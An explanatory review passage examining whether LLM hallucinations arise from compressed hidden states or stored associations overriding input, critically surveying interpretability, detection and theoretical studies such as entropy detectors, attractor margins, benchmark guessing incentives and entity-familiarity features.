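The effective rank depends on which hidden-state vectors are included. They could come from successive tokens of one answer, from several answers to the same question, or from slightly different wordings of one question. A model that always answers 1937 might have a low effective rank across its answers even if its hidden states vary a lot within each one. Length also matters because n vectors can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so the effective rank can't exceed 9 for a 10-token answer or 99 for a 100-token answer.

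*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) suggests low effective rank as one possible reason for confident errors. If the hidden state has lost the distinctions needed to answer correctly, small changes to the question move it only within a narrow region, and the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

Okutomi's experiment tested the related question of whether confident errors are fragile. It added small random noise to the input vectors of yes-or-no factual questions and measured how far the final hidden state moved relative to the noise. In three open models, the state moved 0.4% to 6.1% further for confident wrong answers than for confident correct ones. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the margin of error excluded a difference of more than 10% in either direction, but the third model's result was inconclusive. Confident errors therefore seem about as stable as confident correct answers.

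The distance a state moves doesn't determine how many independent directions it moves in. Suppose four small changes to a question each move the state by one unit. If the movements are all left or right, their effective rank is 1. If one is left, one right, one up and one down, the effective rank is 2, although the average distance is the same. Okutomi proposes comparing this rank for wrong and correct answers but did not measure it, and describes compression as a mechanism to test rather than a finding.

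Stability can also have a simpler cause, the length of the hidden-state vectors. Qwen2.5's are much longer than Llama's, and the model rescales them inside each layer, so the same disturbance has less effect. Noise of length 1 is 10% of a vector of length 10 but only 1% of a vector of length 100.

Studies that measured dimension directly suggest that hidden states vary in more directions when the text is false. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024) estimated the number of directions in which hidden states vary around a given point, and found that it was lower for correct answers. Human-written answers had lower values than untruthful model answers at every position, so position alone can't explain the difference. But authorship might, because a model may process human prose differently whether or not it is true. The estimate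 also tended to rise as models learned to follow instructions, and it correlated with how well they generalised, so a high dimension doesn't necessarily indicate error.

*D-Score* (2026) argues geometrically that false text might increase the number of directions in a model's hidden states. It uses numerical rank, which counts only the directions that are not negligible next to the strongest. If a claim in the text conflicts with what the model represents internally, the hidden states may have to encode both the claim and weaker signals of uncertainty. For example, if a model reads "1937" after a document that says 1932, its hidden states might encode both years. The argument shows only that the rank can rise, and it applies to text that a model reads as well as text that it writes.

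Effective rank can also measure disagreement between answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calculates it from hidden states across several answers and layers to measure uncertainty. A model that gives five different years for the bridge should have more varied states than one that gives the same year five times. This can help detect hallucinations, but it doesn't show whether the computation behind any single answer was compressed.

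### Features and paths

The most direct evidence for compression comes from the feature graphs that Damianos and colleagues traced in Gemma 3-4B-IT. The averages for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers to questions about images, as labelled by GPT-5, were:

| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features in a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers that a path spans | 32.30 | 32.34 |
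| Distance between linked tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Strongest feature's share of activity | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Entropy of feature use | 3.75 | 3.71 |

The paths in hallucinated answers linked tokens that were about 7% closer together than in correct answers, and their activity was slightly more concentrated, but they did not have fewer steps or cross fewer layers. Measured by the exponential of the entropy, as in effective rank, activity was spread over the equivalent of 42.4 equally active features in correct answers and 40.7 in hallucinated ones. The differences in token distance, the strongest feature's share and entropy were statistically significant.

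Differences this small could easily have other causes. In a separate analysis of photo captions, the same researchers found that rare words activated an average of 49.4 features per layer, while common words activated 35.4. If the hallucinated answers contained more common words, that alone could have made their activity more concentrated. Token distance depends on the length of the question and on how far into the answer a word appears, and the paper describes no control for either.

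A model can also answer correctly while barely using the image. When Damianos and colleagues paired pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?", the traced graphs had hardly any connections between the image and the answer. A simple graph may just mean that the question was easy or that the model didn't need the picture.

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, found that the number of active features rises when the input makes less sense. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Shuffling the words of a text activated up to 81 more features on average in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Shuffling small squares of an image activated up to 38 more in a vision model. The increases were largest in the middle layers. They were smaller when the researchers shuffled longer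 phrases or larger squares, which preserved more of the original structure.

They also fed the vision model images of pure noise and trained autoencoders on the resulting hidden states. Many of the autoencoders' features responded to coherent categories of real photographs. A model can therefore impose familiar concepts on an input that contains none, which fits the idea that models rely on learned associations when the input contains little information. But the shuffling experiments suggest that models use more concepts in such cases, so relying on learned associations doesn't have to involve compression.

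Part of the increase could come from the autoencoders themselves. Those in the shuffling experiments were trained on ordinary text and images, so they may need more features to approximate the unfamiliar states that shuffled inputs produce.

The link between the number of concepts and hallucination is also indirect. Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles, and another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). A prediction based on which concepts were active in one middle layer while Gemma processed the prompt, and how strongly, explained about 27% of the variation in these scores. The study did not compare the number of active concepts in hallucinated and faithful summaries.

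Switching off the ten concepts most closely linked to hallucination reduced the average score for the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. This suggests these concepts contribute to the errors. However, the researchers had picked these summaries for their high scores, so almost any change to the model might have lowered the average.

### When the model never learned the fact

If a hallucinating model's hidden state collapses onto a stored association, it should end up close to the states the model reaches when it recalls a fact. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) tested this in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to associate 1,600 made-up identifiers with five-digit codes, then asked it for the codes of identifiers it had never seen.

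They describe each learned fact as an attractor, a region that hidden states move towards when the model recalls the fact. To find its centre, they averaged the hidden states from differently worded questions about the same identifier. Then, for each new question, they measured

margin = distance from the hidden state to the nearest centre

at the point where the model was about to write the first digit. The margin was below 32 for correct recall and above 104 for hallucinated codes. Differently worded questions about a learned fact led to similar states, which is a kind of compression, but it happened when the model was right.

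The hidden states then kept changing as the model wrote the code. In 29 of 60 cases they did not settle, as the researchers' theory predicts for facts the model never learned. In the other 31, they moved into the region of a fact about another identifier, and the model became more certain of its output. These 31 cases fit the compression hypothesis better. However, when an invented code matched a memorised one, the memorised code belonged to the nearest stored identifier only about 16% of the time. Liang and colleagues attribute most of the matches to a general bias in the model's output layer rather than to recall of a neighbouring fact.

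The margin also perfectly separated right from wrong answers on 196 ordinary factual questions that the model answered without the extra training. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.858. These results count against the idea that false answers come from a collapse onto stored facts, because a large margin means that a state is far from known facts. They don't measure compression directly, because a large margin doesn't mean that the state varies in more directions.

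Another experiment in the study supports the rest of the hypothesis better, because it shows that strongly stored facts can make a model ignore its input. When the researchers trained the feed-forward layers on 53 phrasings of each question, the model recalled every code but could no longer read a code from its prompt, even when nothing conflicted with that code. When they trained only the weights that control which tokens attention heads attend to, the model read 95% of the codes in the prompt but recalled only 12% of the stored ones.

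Even then, the stored facts did not fully replace the input. When the prompt gave one code and the weights held another, the model's output matched the stored code about 77% of the time at the first digit but hardly more often than chance by the fifth. Intensive training on 1,600 codes is also very different from ordinary training, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

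Distance from learned facts may also be less useful for detecting false answers that build on a familiar association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated hallucinations that draw on stored associations from those that don't. Detectors that use hidden states were significantly better at finding the second kind. If models converge on familiar states when they hallucinate from stored associations, they seem to do much the same when they recall a fact correctly.

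### Early settling and uncertain output

If a model retrieved a stored answer directly, it should favour the word it eventually outputs from an early layer onward. In LUMINA's knowledge score, however, settling on a word in late layers counts as a sign of hallucination. The score also reflects uncertainty, but it does not support the idea that hallucinating models settle early.

The early commitment that Akarlar describes happens over successive words of the answer, not over the layers that compute each word, so it is compatible with late settling at each word. For example, a model may settle on "1937" only in its final layers and then keep to that year for the rest of the paragraph.

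Early settling should also mean low output entropy (little uncertainty about the next token). *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared output entropy in faithful and hallucinated answers from ten models on eight question-answering datasets. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 model-dataset pairs.

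The median difference was small, at 0.19 standard deviations. If entropy followed a bell curve in both groups, a random token from a hallucinated answer would have higher entropy than one from a faithful answer only about 55% of the time. The distributions also differed in shape after the researchers removed the difference in averages, which suggests that a few very uncertain tokens may matter more than a general rise in entropy.

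Their detector therefore combines the average and the maximum entropy of an answer:

score = √(F(average entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

where F gives the share of tokens in faithful answers with entropy at or below that value. If the average is at the 70th percentile and the maximum at the 90th, the score is √(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.79. The version that needs no labels for its reference answers had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B and 0.62 to 0.74 on GPT-4o mini. Villani and colleagues built the reference distribution from the same answers that they scored, so performance on new answers could be lower. The maximum also tends to rise with answer length, as it does for attention entropy.

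The strength of the signal varies between tasks. Wang and colleagues compared HaluEval with news summaries and found that low confidence was a better sign of hallucination in the summaries than in HaluEval. Measures of the activation values in hidden states did not separate hallucinated from factual output well.

Some hallucinations do come with very low output entropy. About 13% of those in the experiment with invented identifiers had almost none. Liang and colleagues also found that as models grow, they hallucinate less often overall but are confident in a larger share of their hallucinations. They estimate that share as

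confident share = exp(−c / average gap)

where the gap is the difference between the raw scores of the two most likely tokens on wrong answers, and c is about 5.9 for the threshold they used. With an average gap of 3, about 14% of hallucinations are confident, while with a gap of 12, about 61% are.

The researchers attribute this confidence to training, which widens the gap between the top two scores for familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. If they are right, a larger model can be very sure of a false word without entering any special state, so its confidence may not be a sign of compression.

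### Facts that do not fit in the weights

Compression in training is a better-established cause of false statements. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, proved a theorem about facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as phone numbers. Their idealised model has to give high scores to true claims and low scores to false ones, using limited memory. When true claims are a tiny fraction of all plausible claims, the least memory it needs is

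bits per fact = KL(scores of true claims ‖ scores of false claims)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are. The more clearly the model separates true claims from false ones, the more memory it needs.

With a standard penalty for wrong scores, the most efficient strategy is to give every true claim the same high score, give most false claims a score of 0, and give a small share, q, of false claims the same high score as the true ones. The formula then becomes

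bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 10 bits per fact, q is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. If there are a billion plausible false claims, the model accepts about a million of them.

To see why, suppose a model stores a short fingerprint of each fact instead of the whole fact. It accepts every true claim because the claim's fingerprint is stored, but some false claims happen to have the same fingerprint as a fact. "The bridge opened in 1937" might be one of them. Raising the threshold for acceptance doesn't help in the idealised case, because any threshold that rejects this claim also rejects the true ones.

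Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. When the transformers had one parameter per string, some strings not on the list scored as high as strings on it. Separating the two sets of scores took about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers, the excess was 14% to 22%. The trained models came fairly close to the most efficient strategy, but their scores were more spread out than the theory predicts.

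The theorem explains how a model can be confident in a fact it never learned, but it doesn't imply that anything changes inside the model when it states that fact. The information is lost during training, and the same weights produce both true and false answers. The proof and experiments deal with the final scores, not hidden states. In the idealised case, the scores look exactly the same whether the model is right or hallucinating.

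The theorem also doesn't account for the source document, so it could explain why a model treats 1937 as plausible, but not why the model would write 1937 when given a document that says 1932. Guo and Li argue that supplying documents reduces hallucination because the model no longer has to fit the facts into its weights.

### The order of the evidence

Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, use "compression" in another sense, to mean encoding text in fewer bits. A model that predicts text well could be used to encode it this way, so training a model to predict is equivalent to training it to compress. They argue that a model can compress text well on average over all the orders in which a set of passages might appear, and still do badly with the one order it is given.

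They tested this on 3,059 yes-or-no decisions, each with 3 to 60 passages of evidence. Rearranging the passages changed the probabilities that Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the answers, and the variation grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages. Averaging the probabilities over 16 orderings of the passages improved both models' predictions, but Qwen's much more than Llama's. In the bridge example, a model might be 90% sure of 1932 when the relevant passage comes first but only 60% sure when it comes in the middle. The passage's position would then affect the answer even if the model had no stored date for the bridge.

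They also propose a rule for when a model should answer. It first calculates how much information the model needs to reach a target reliability, using the lowest probability that it gives to the correct outcome in any order:

required information = KL(target reliability ‖ lowest probability)

For a target of 95% and a lowest probability of 0.10, this is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.90), or 1.99. With a lowest probability of 0.02, it is 3.52. The model answers only if the estimated available information is at least this value. If the estimate is 2.0, the model answers in the first case but not the second.

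In a test, a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B hallucinated at most 0.7% of the answers under this rule and declined to answer about 24% of the time. But the calculation used the correct labels, so the result does not show how well the rule would work when the answers can't be checked. Chlon and colleagues limit the method to decisions that a person or program can verify, and say that it does not cover unrestricted writing.

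Their experiment on the amount of evidence gives more information about how the model uses the source. They always gave the model four passages but randomly varied how many supported the answer. Going from none to three reduced hallucination by 17.6 percentage points. Since the number of passages stayed the same, a shorter prompt can't explain the improvement. But the study measured only output probabilities. A model might hallucinate more with fewer supporting passages simply because it has less evidence, without its hidden states becoming more compressed.

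## Can hallucination occur without this shift?

Hallucination can occur without this shift. A model can make a false statement because it relies too much on its input, never learned the relevant fact, fails to retrieve a fact it learned, or answers a question it should have declined. None of these requires the shift, though some can happen together with it. Vision-language models can also misread an unclear part of an image while attending to it.

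Most of the evidence comes from questions asked without a source document, so it applies more to factual hallucination than to summaries that contradict their source.

### Relying too much on the input

Irrelevant text can change a model's answer. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3 8B complete the sentence "The original language of A Secret was", and it answered French. When they put a statement that Honda produces the Honda Civic before the sentence, it answered Japanese. They suggest that the model identifies the type of answer it needs, here a language, and then combines that type with a feature from the irrelevant part of the prompt, here Honda's home country.

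They tested about 27,600 such questions, each with 3,900 irrelevant statements. Accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1% in Llama-3 8B, but 38.3% of the answers changed, so the drop in accuracy understates the effect. They also annotated 500 candidate answers that became likely only after the irrelevant text. Of these, 81.6% used a feature of that text, 84.4% were of the right type, and 71.0% met both criteria. The 71.0% adds little, because the first two figures already imply that at least 66% met both. A separate statistical test found a strong association between each statement and the new answers that appeared with it, so coincidence is unlikely.

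The researchers then traced the two influences inside the model. In one example, the logit lens showed "languages" as the top word in the middle layers, then "English", and "Japanese" only at the end. Information from the question began reaching the final position at about layer 8, and information from the irrelevant text at about layer 17. When the researchers blocked attention to the irrelevant text in two layers, 465 of 1,000 answers that had depended on that text changed to an answer the model also favoured without it. Blocking attention in two random layers had a much smaller effect on the probabilities.

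These errors don't fit the hypothesis, because less attention to part of the input made them less likely. But stored knowledge still played a role. Japan doesn't appear in the prompt, so the link from Honda to Japan must come from the weights, as does the answer "French". A measure of how much stored knowledge contributes might not distinguish the two answers.

A better test is to delete the suspect text, such as the second bridge in the bridge example. If the error came from neglecting the input, it should remain after the deletion.

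Cheng and colleagues used models without instruction training and artificially paired statements with questions, so their results don't show how often such errors occur in normal use. The effect was about as common in Llama-3 70B as in the 8B model, so increasing model size alone doesn't seem to remove it.

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens as misleading text accumulates. They ran 16 rounds on questions from TruthfulQA, starting with no added text and adding one snippet per round. One series of snippets was mostly accurate but contained subtle errors, while the other was unrelated or misleading. With the partly flawed series, Llama-3.2-1B's hallucination rate rose from 0.78 after one snippet to about 0.90 after 15. With the unrelated or misleading series, the rate reached 1.00 in all six models by the fifth snippet. Hidden states and attention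 also moved further from where they had started.

There are reasons to doubt these results, which seem to show that bad input causes hallucinations. Hallucination rates were already 0.78 to 0.96 after one snippet, partly because the test was strict. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it failed any of three checks. One check flags any name or number missing from the reference answers, so a correct answer with an extra detail could fail.

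The scores also look wrong. After nine snippets, answers from five models in three families had exactly the same similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228 with partly flawed snippets and 0.8119 with unrelated ones. Different models would almost never write answers with identical scores. Perhaps the scored text included the snippets, which were the same for every model. If so, the rising hallucination rate may partly reflect errors that the researchers inserted.

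Wei and colleagues' measure of attention drift will be high whether the answer is right or wrong, because it compares attention over a short prompt with attention over a much longer one. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed about 0.69, and it was already about 0.67 after one snippet. Wei and colleagues report that it levels off at about 0.69, but they interpret this as attention "locking" onto false content and making errors hard to correct.

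### Never learning the fact

If someone's birthday never appears in the training data, a model can't work it out from other facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training leads models to guess in such cases, and that common tests reward guessing.

The first part of their argument links writing to judging. Suppose researchers use a language model to sort statements into true and false, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Half the statements are true, and the other half are false ones picked at random. If the model sorts badly, it must also write falsehoods:

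rate of false answers ≥ 2 × sorting error − valid answers / false answers − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data, and it is usually small after pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the fraction is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 40% of birthday statements and δ is 0, at least 79% of its answers about birthdays will be false.

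For facts with no pattern to learn, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training data contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the same guess would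 earn 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, on average.

The argument applies to any model that learns a distribution of text, and Kalai and colleagues say that it doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction. It therefore explains why models guess, but not which internal mechanism produces a particular guess. One model might choose a date almost at random, while another might recall the birthday of someone with a similar name. If both give the same probabilities to the same dates, the inequality applies equally to both, even though only the second draws on a particular stored association.

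The framework also covers errors about the input itself. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, got it right by spelling out the word. Kalai and colleagues suggest the task is hard for V3 because models process tokens rather than letters. V3's answer contradicts the prompt, but neither a rare fact nor a strong stored answer seems to have caused the error.

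To test whether a wrong answer comes from a missing fact or from stored knowledge overriding the input, researchers could give the model a document containing the fact. A model that never learned the fact has no particular answer of its own, so it should usually give the document's. If it repeats the wrong answer it gave without the document, a stored association is a more likely cause. Researchers could also reward a model for admitting uncertainty. If it then guesses less but uses documents no differently, the drop in guessing is better explained by its incentives than by how much it relies on the source.

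### Storing the fact but not retrieving it

A model may also give a wrong answer even though its weights store the right one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the missing name or date and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact in both directions without that text. For example, they might ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and where Oasis played its first gig.

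GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without thinking (writing intermediate steps before answering). Across the study, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. So missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain most of these models' errors on Wikipedia facts, though it may explain errors on rarer facts, such as private individuals' birthdays.

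However, the gap between storage and recall depends heavily on how each is defined. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of success on each task or question, it would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. With an 80% chance, the figures would be 96% and 41%. The definitions alone could therefore produce the pattern Calderon and colleagues found when they compared popular facts with obscure ones, a small difference in storage and a large difference in recall. Results on the same fact aren't independent, so this example exaggerates the effect.

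Another of their results is harder to explain this way. Models were worse at answering reversed questions than direct ones, but no worse at picking the right answer from a list.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) distinguish three questions: whether researchers can decode the right answer from the model's internal state, whether an intervention can recover it, and whether the model then generates the full answer. Their main tests used 500 factual questions and eight smaller models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

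An answer counted as decodable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. The answer was decodable in 23–42% of failures with the logit lens and 27–31% with a trained probe, compared with 10–15% with a probe trained on random labels. However, the logit lens, an improved version of it and the trained probe all agreed on only 10–16% of failures, so the rate depends on the method.

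To test recovery, they looked at the scores just before the model chooses a word:

margin = score of the right token − score of its strongest competitor

An intervention raised the final state's support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. This put the right token first in 83–92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in less than 1%. Because the intervention uses the correct answer, it can't show what caused the error. Decodable answers were harder to recover than others with a similar margin, so a decodable answer isn't necessarily one that the model almost gave.

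Even when the researchers applied this change while the model was generating its answer, only 30–38% of the failures became fully correct answers. Several people's names may start with the same token, and the model still has to produce the rest of the name.

A preference for common words played some part in these errors but was rarely enough to explain them. In 67–82% of failures, the model's average final state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and the tokens it favoured tended to be common, which looks like a parametric prior. But removing the direction associated with word frequency recovered the right token in only 2–5% of failures.

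Sometimes a model got a question wrong but answered it correctly when the researchers changed only the formatting and instructions around it. Copying the outputs of late feed-forward layers from the successful version into the failed one restored the right first token in 50–90% of cases, compared with at most 10% when the outputs came from a different question. Each model had only 18 to 45 such pairs. The result still matters for detectors like ReDeEP, which treat large changes from late feed-forward layers as a sign of hallucination, because here those layers helped produce the correct answer.

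A separate paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), used a simpler test, giving models the first token of the correct answer and letting them continue. On English questions with multi-token answers, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while random or incorrect first tokens did not help. The paper acknowledges that the cue also gives away part of the answer. A model given "Marie" as the start of a physicist's name may continue with "Curie" without recalling the fact in question.

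Rewording the question avoids this problem because it doesn't reveal the answer. If the model then consistently answers correctly, it had probably stored the answer. In that case, the original error came from using too little of the relevant stored knowledge, although a stronger association may have interfered.

### Treating an unfamiliar question as a familiar one

Chat models often decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, declining seems to be the default. Internal features for being unable to answer are active for most questions, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model can therefore say that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it declines to name a sport for the unknown "Michael Batkin". If researchers activate the features for familiar names, it names a sport for Batkin too.

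This check can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were active, and suppressing them made the model decline, but the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Activating the features for unfamiliar names also wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, so the explanation is incomplete.

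In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. These features distinguished familiar from unfamiliar athletes, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names made the smaller model decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the feature for familiar names slightly reduced refusals, and in one example led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player. These changes were also large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector.

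The study connects this check to certain attention heads, which fetch facts about a name by attending to it and attend more to familiar names. Strengthening the familiar-name feature, which can lead a model to invent facts, increased this attention to the name in the prompt. Strengthening the other feature, which leads the model to decline, reduced it. This is roughly the opposite of what would be expected if hallucination came from neglecting the input.

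Later tests suggest that recognising an unfamiliar name and declining to answer are separate abilities. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Famous and invented names produced clearly different internal states even in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, yet the models almost never declined to answer. With the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 obscure real ones, compared with 7 of 42 well-known ones.

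In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), an internal signal perfectly distinguished fake names from real ones, but it made refusal words less likely and pushed the model towards inventing an answer. When the model was asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the logit lens showed it was about to write "Nor", copying the start of the name from the question. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that steering could suppress refusals as easily as cause them.

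The explanation also can't apply to every model, because a model that never declines to answer has no default refusal to suppress. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a range of models about people and found that some often said they didn't know, while others always produced a confident biography.

If this check caused the error, weakening the familiar-name signal should make the model decline to answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the check probably wasn't the cause. If it gives the right answer, the signal may have been interfering with retrieval. Since the model can assess a name while reading the question, an error caused by this check could begin before the model writes anything.

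### Several failures under one name

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* shows that a model can use the prompt in different ways even when it makes simple factual errors. The paper had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements, such as where a person was born, and then blocked attention to the person's name. It called an error "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. For example, answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city strongly linked to him, is an associated error, while guessing Portland for someone the model has no stored knowledge about is an unassociated one.

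| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of detectors | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refused after training to refuse them | 33% | 82% |

The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. It is the average score for correct answers, so many correct answers must also fall below it, and a low score doesn't mean that the model ignored the name. The 16% of errors that count as associated is therefore a rough estimate. This share also varies with the subject's popularity. Among the least popular subjects, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors.

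In this experiment, errors that relied more on stored associations did not rely less on the input. Errors based on strong associations depended heavily on the name in the input, and errors that depended little on the name also showed little sign of a stored association with it. The experiment did not include a source document, though, so a stored association could still override one in other settings.

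A broader version of the hypothesis could cover all these cases. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes hallucination as text that comes from the model's prior and passes for a supported answer without enough evidence. On this view, the Honda error comes from a prior link between Honda and Japan, and an invented birthday comes from a prior over plausible dates. When retrieval fails, the model produces a more common word, and a failed familiarity check rests on a general expectation that the model can answer questions about well-known names.

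But a prior in this loose sense contributes to every word, right or wrong. The broad version no longer predicts that attention to the source will fall, since attention to irrelevant text helped cause the Honda error. It also doesn't predict that stored knowledge will contribute more, since some models fail to use a fact they have stored. The paper makes one testable prediction, that telling a model to refuse when it lacks evidence will be unreliable because its assessment of the evidence is part of what fails. But that prediction concerns refusal, and testing it wouldn't show whether the model made too little use of a source.

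The hypothesis is testable only if researchers identify both the source and the competing association before the experiment, as in the tests for the bridge example. If those tests point to another cause, the hypothesis is wrong about that error. It could still be right about others, but researchers would need to run the same tests on a representative set of errors to find out how many. None of the studies described here has done this.
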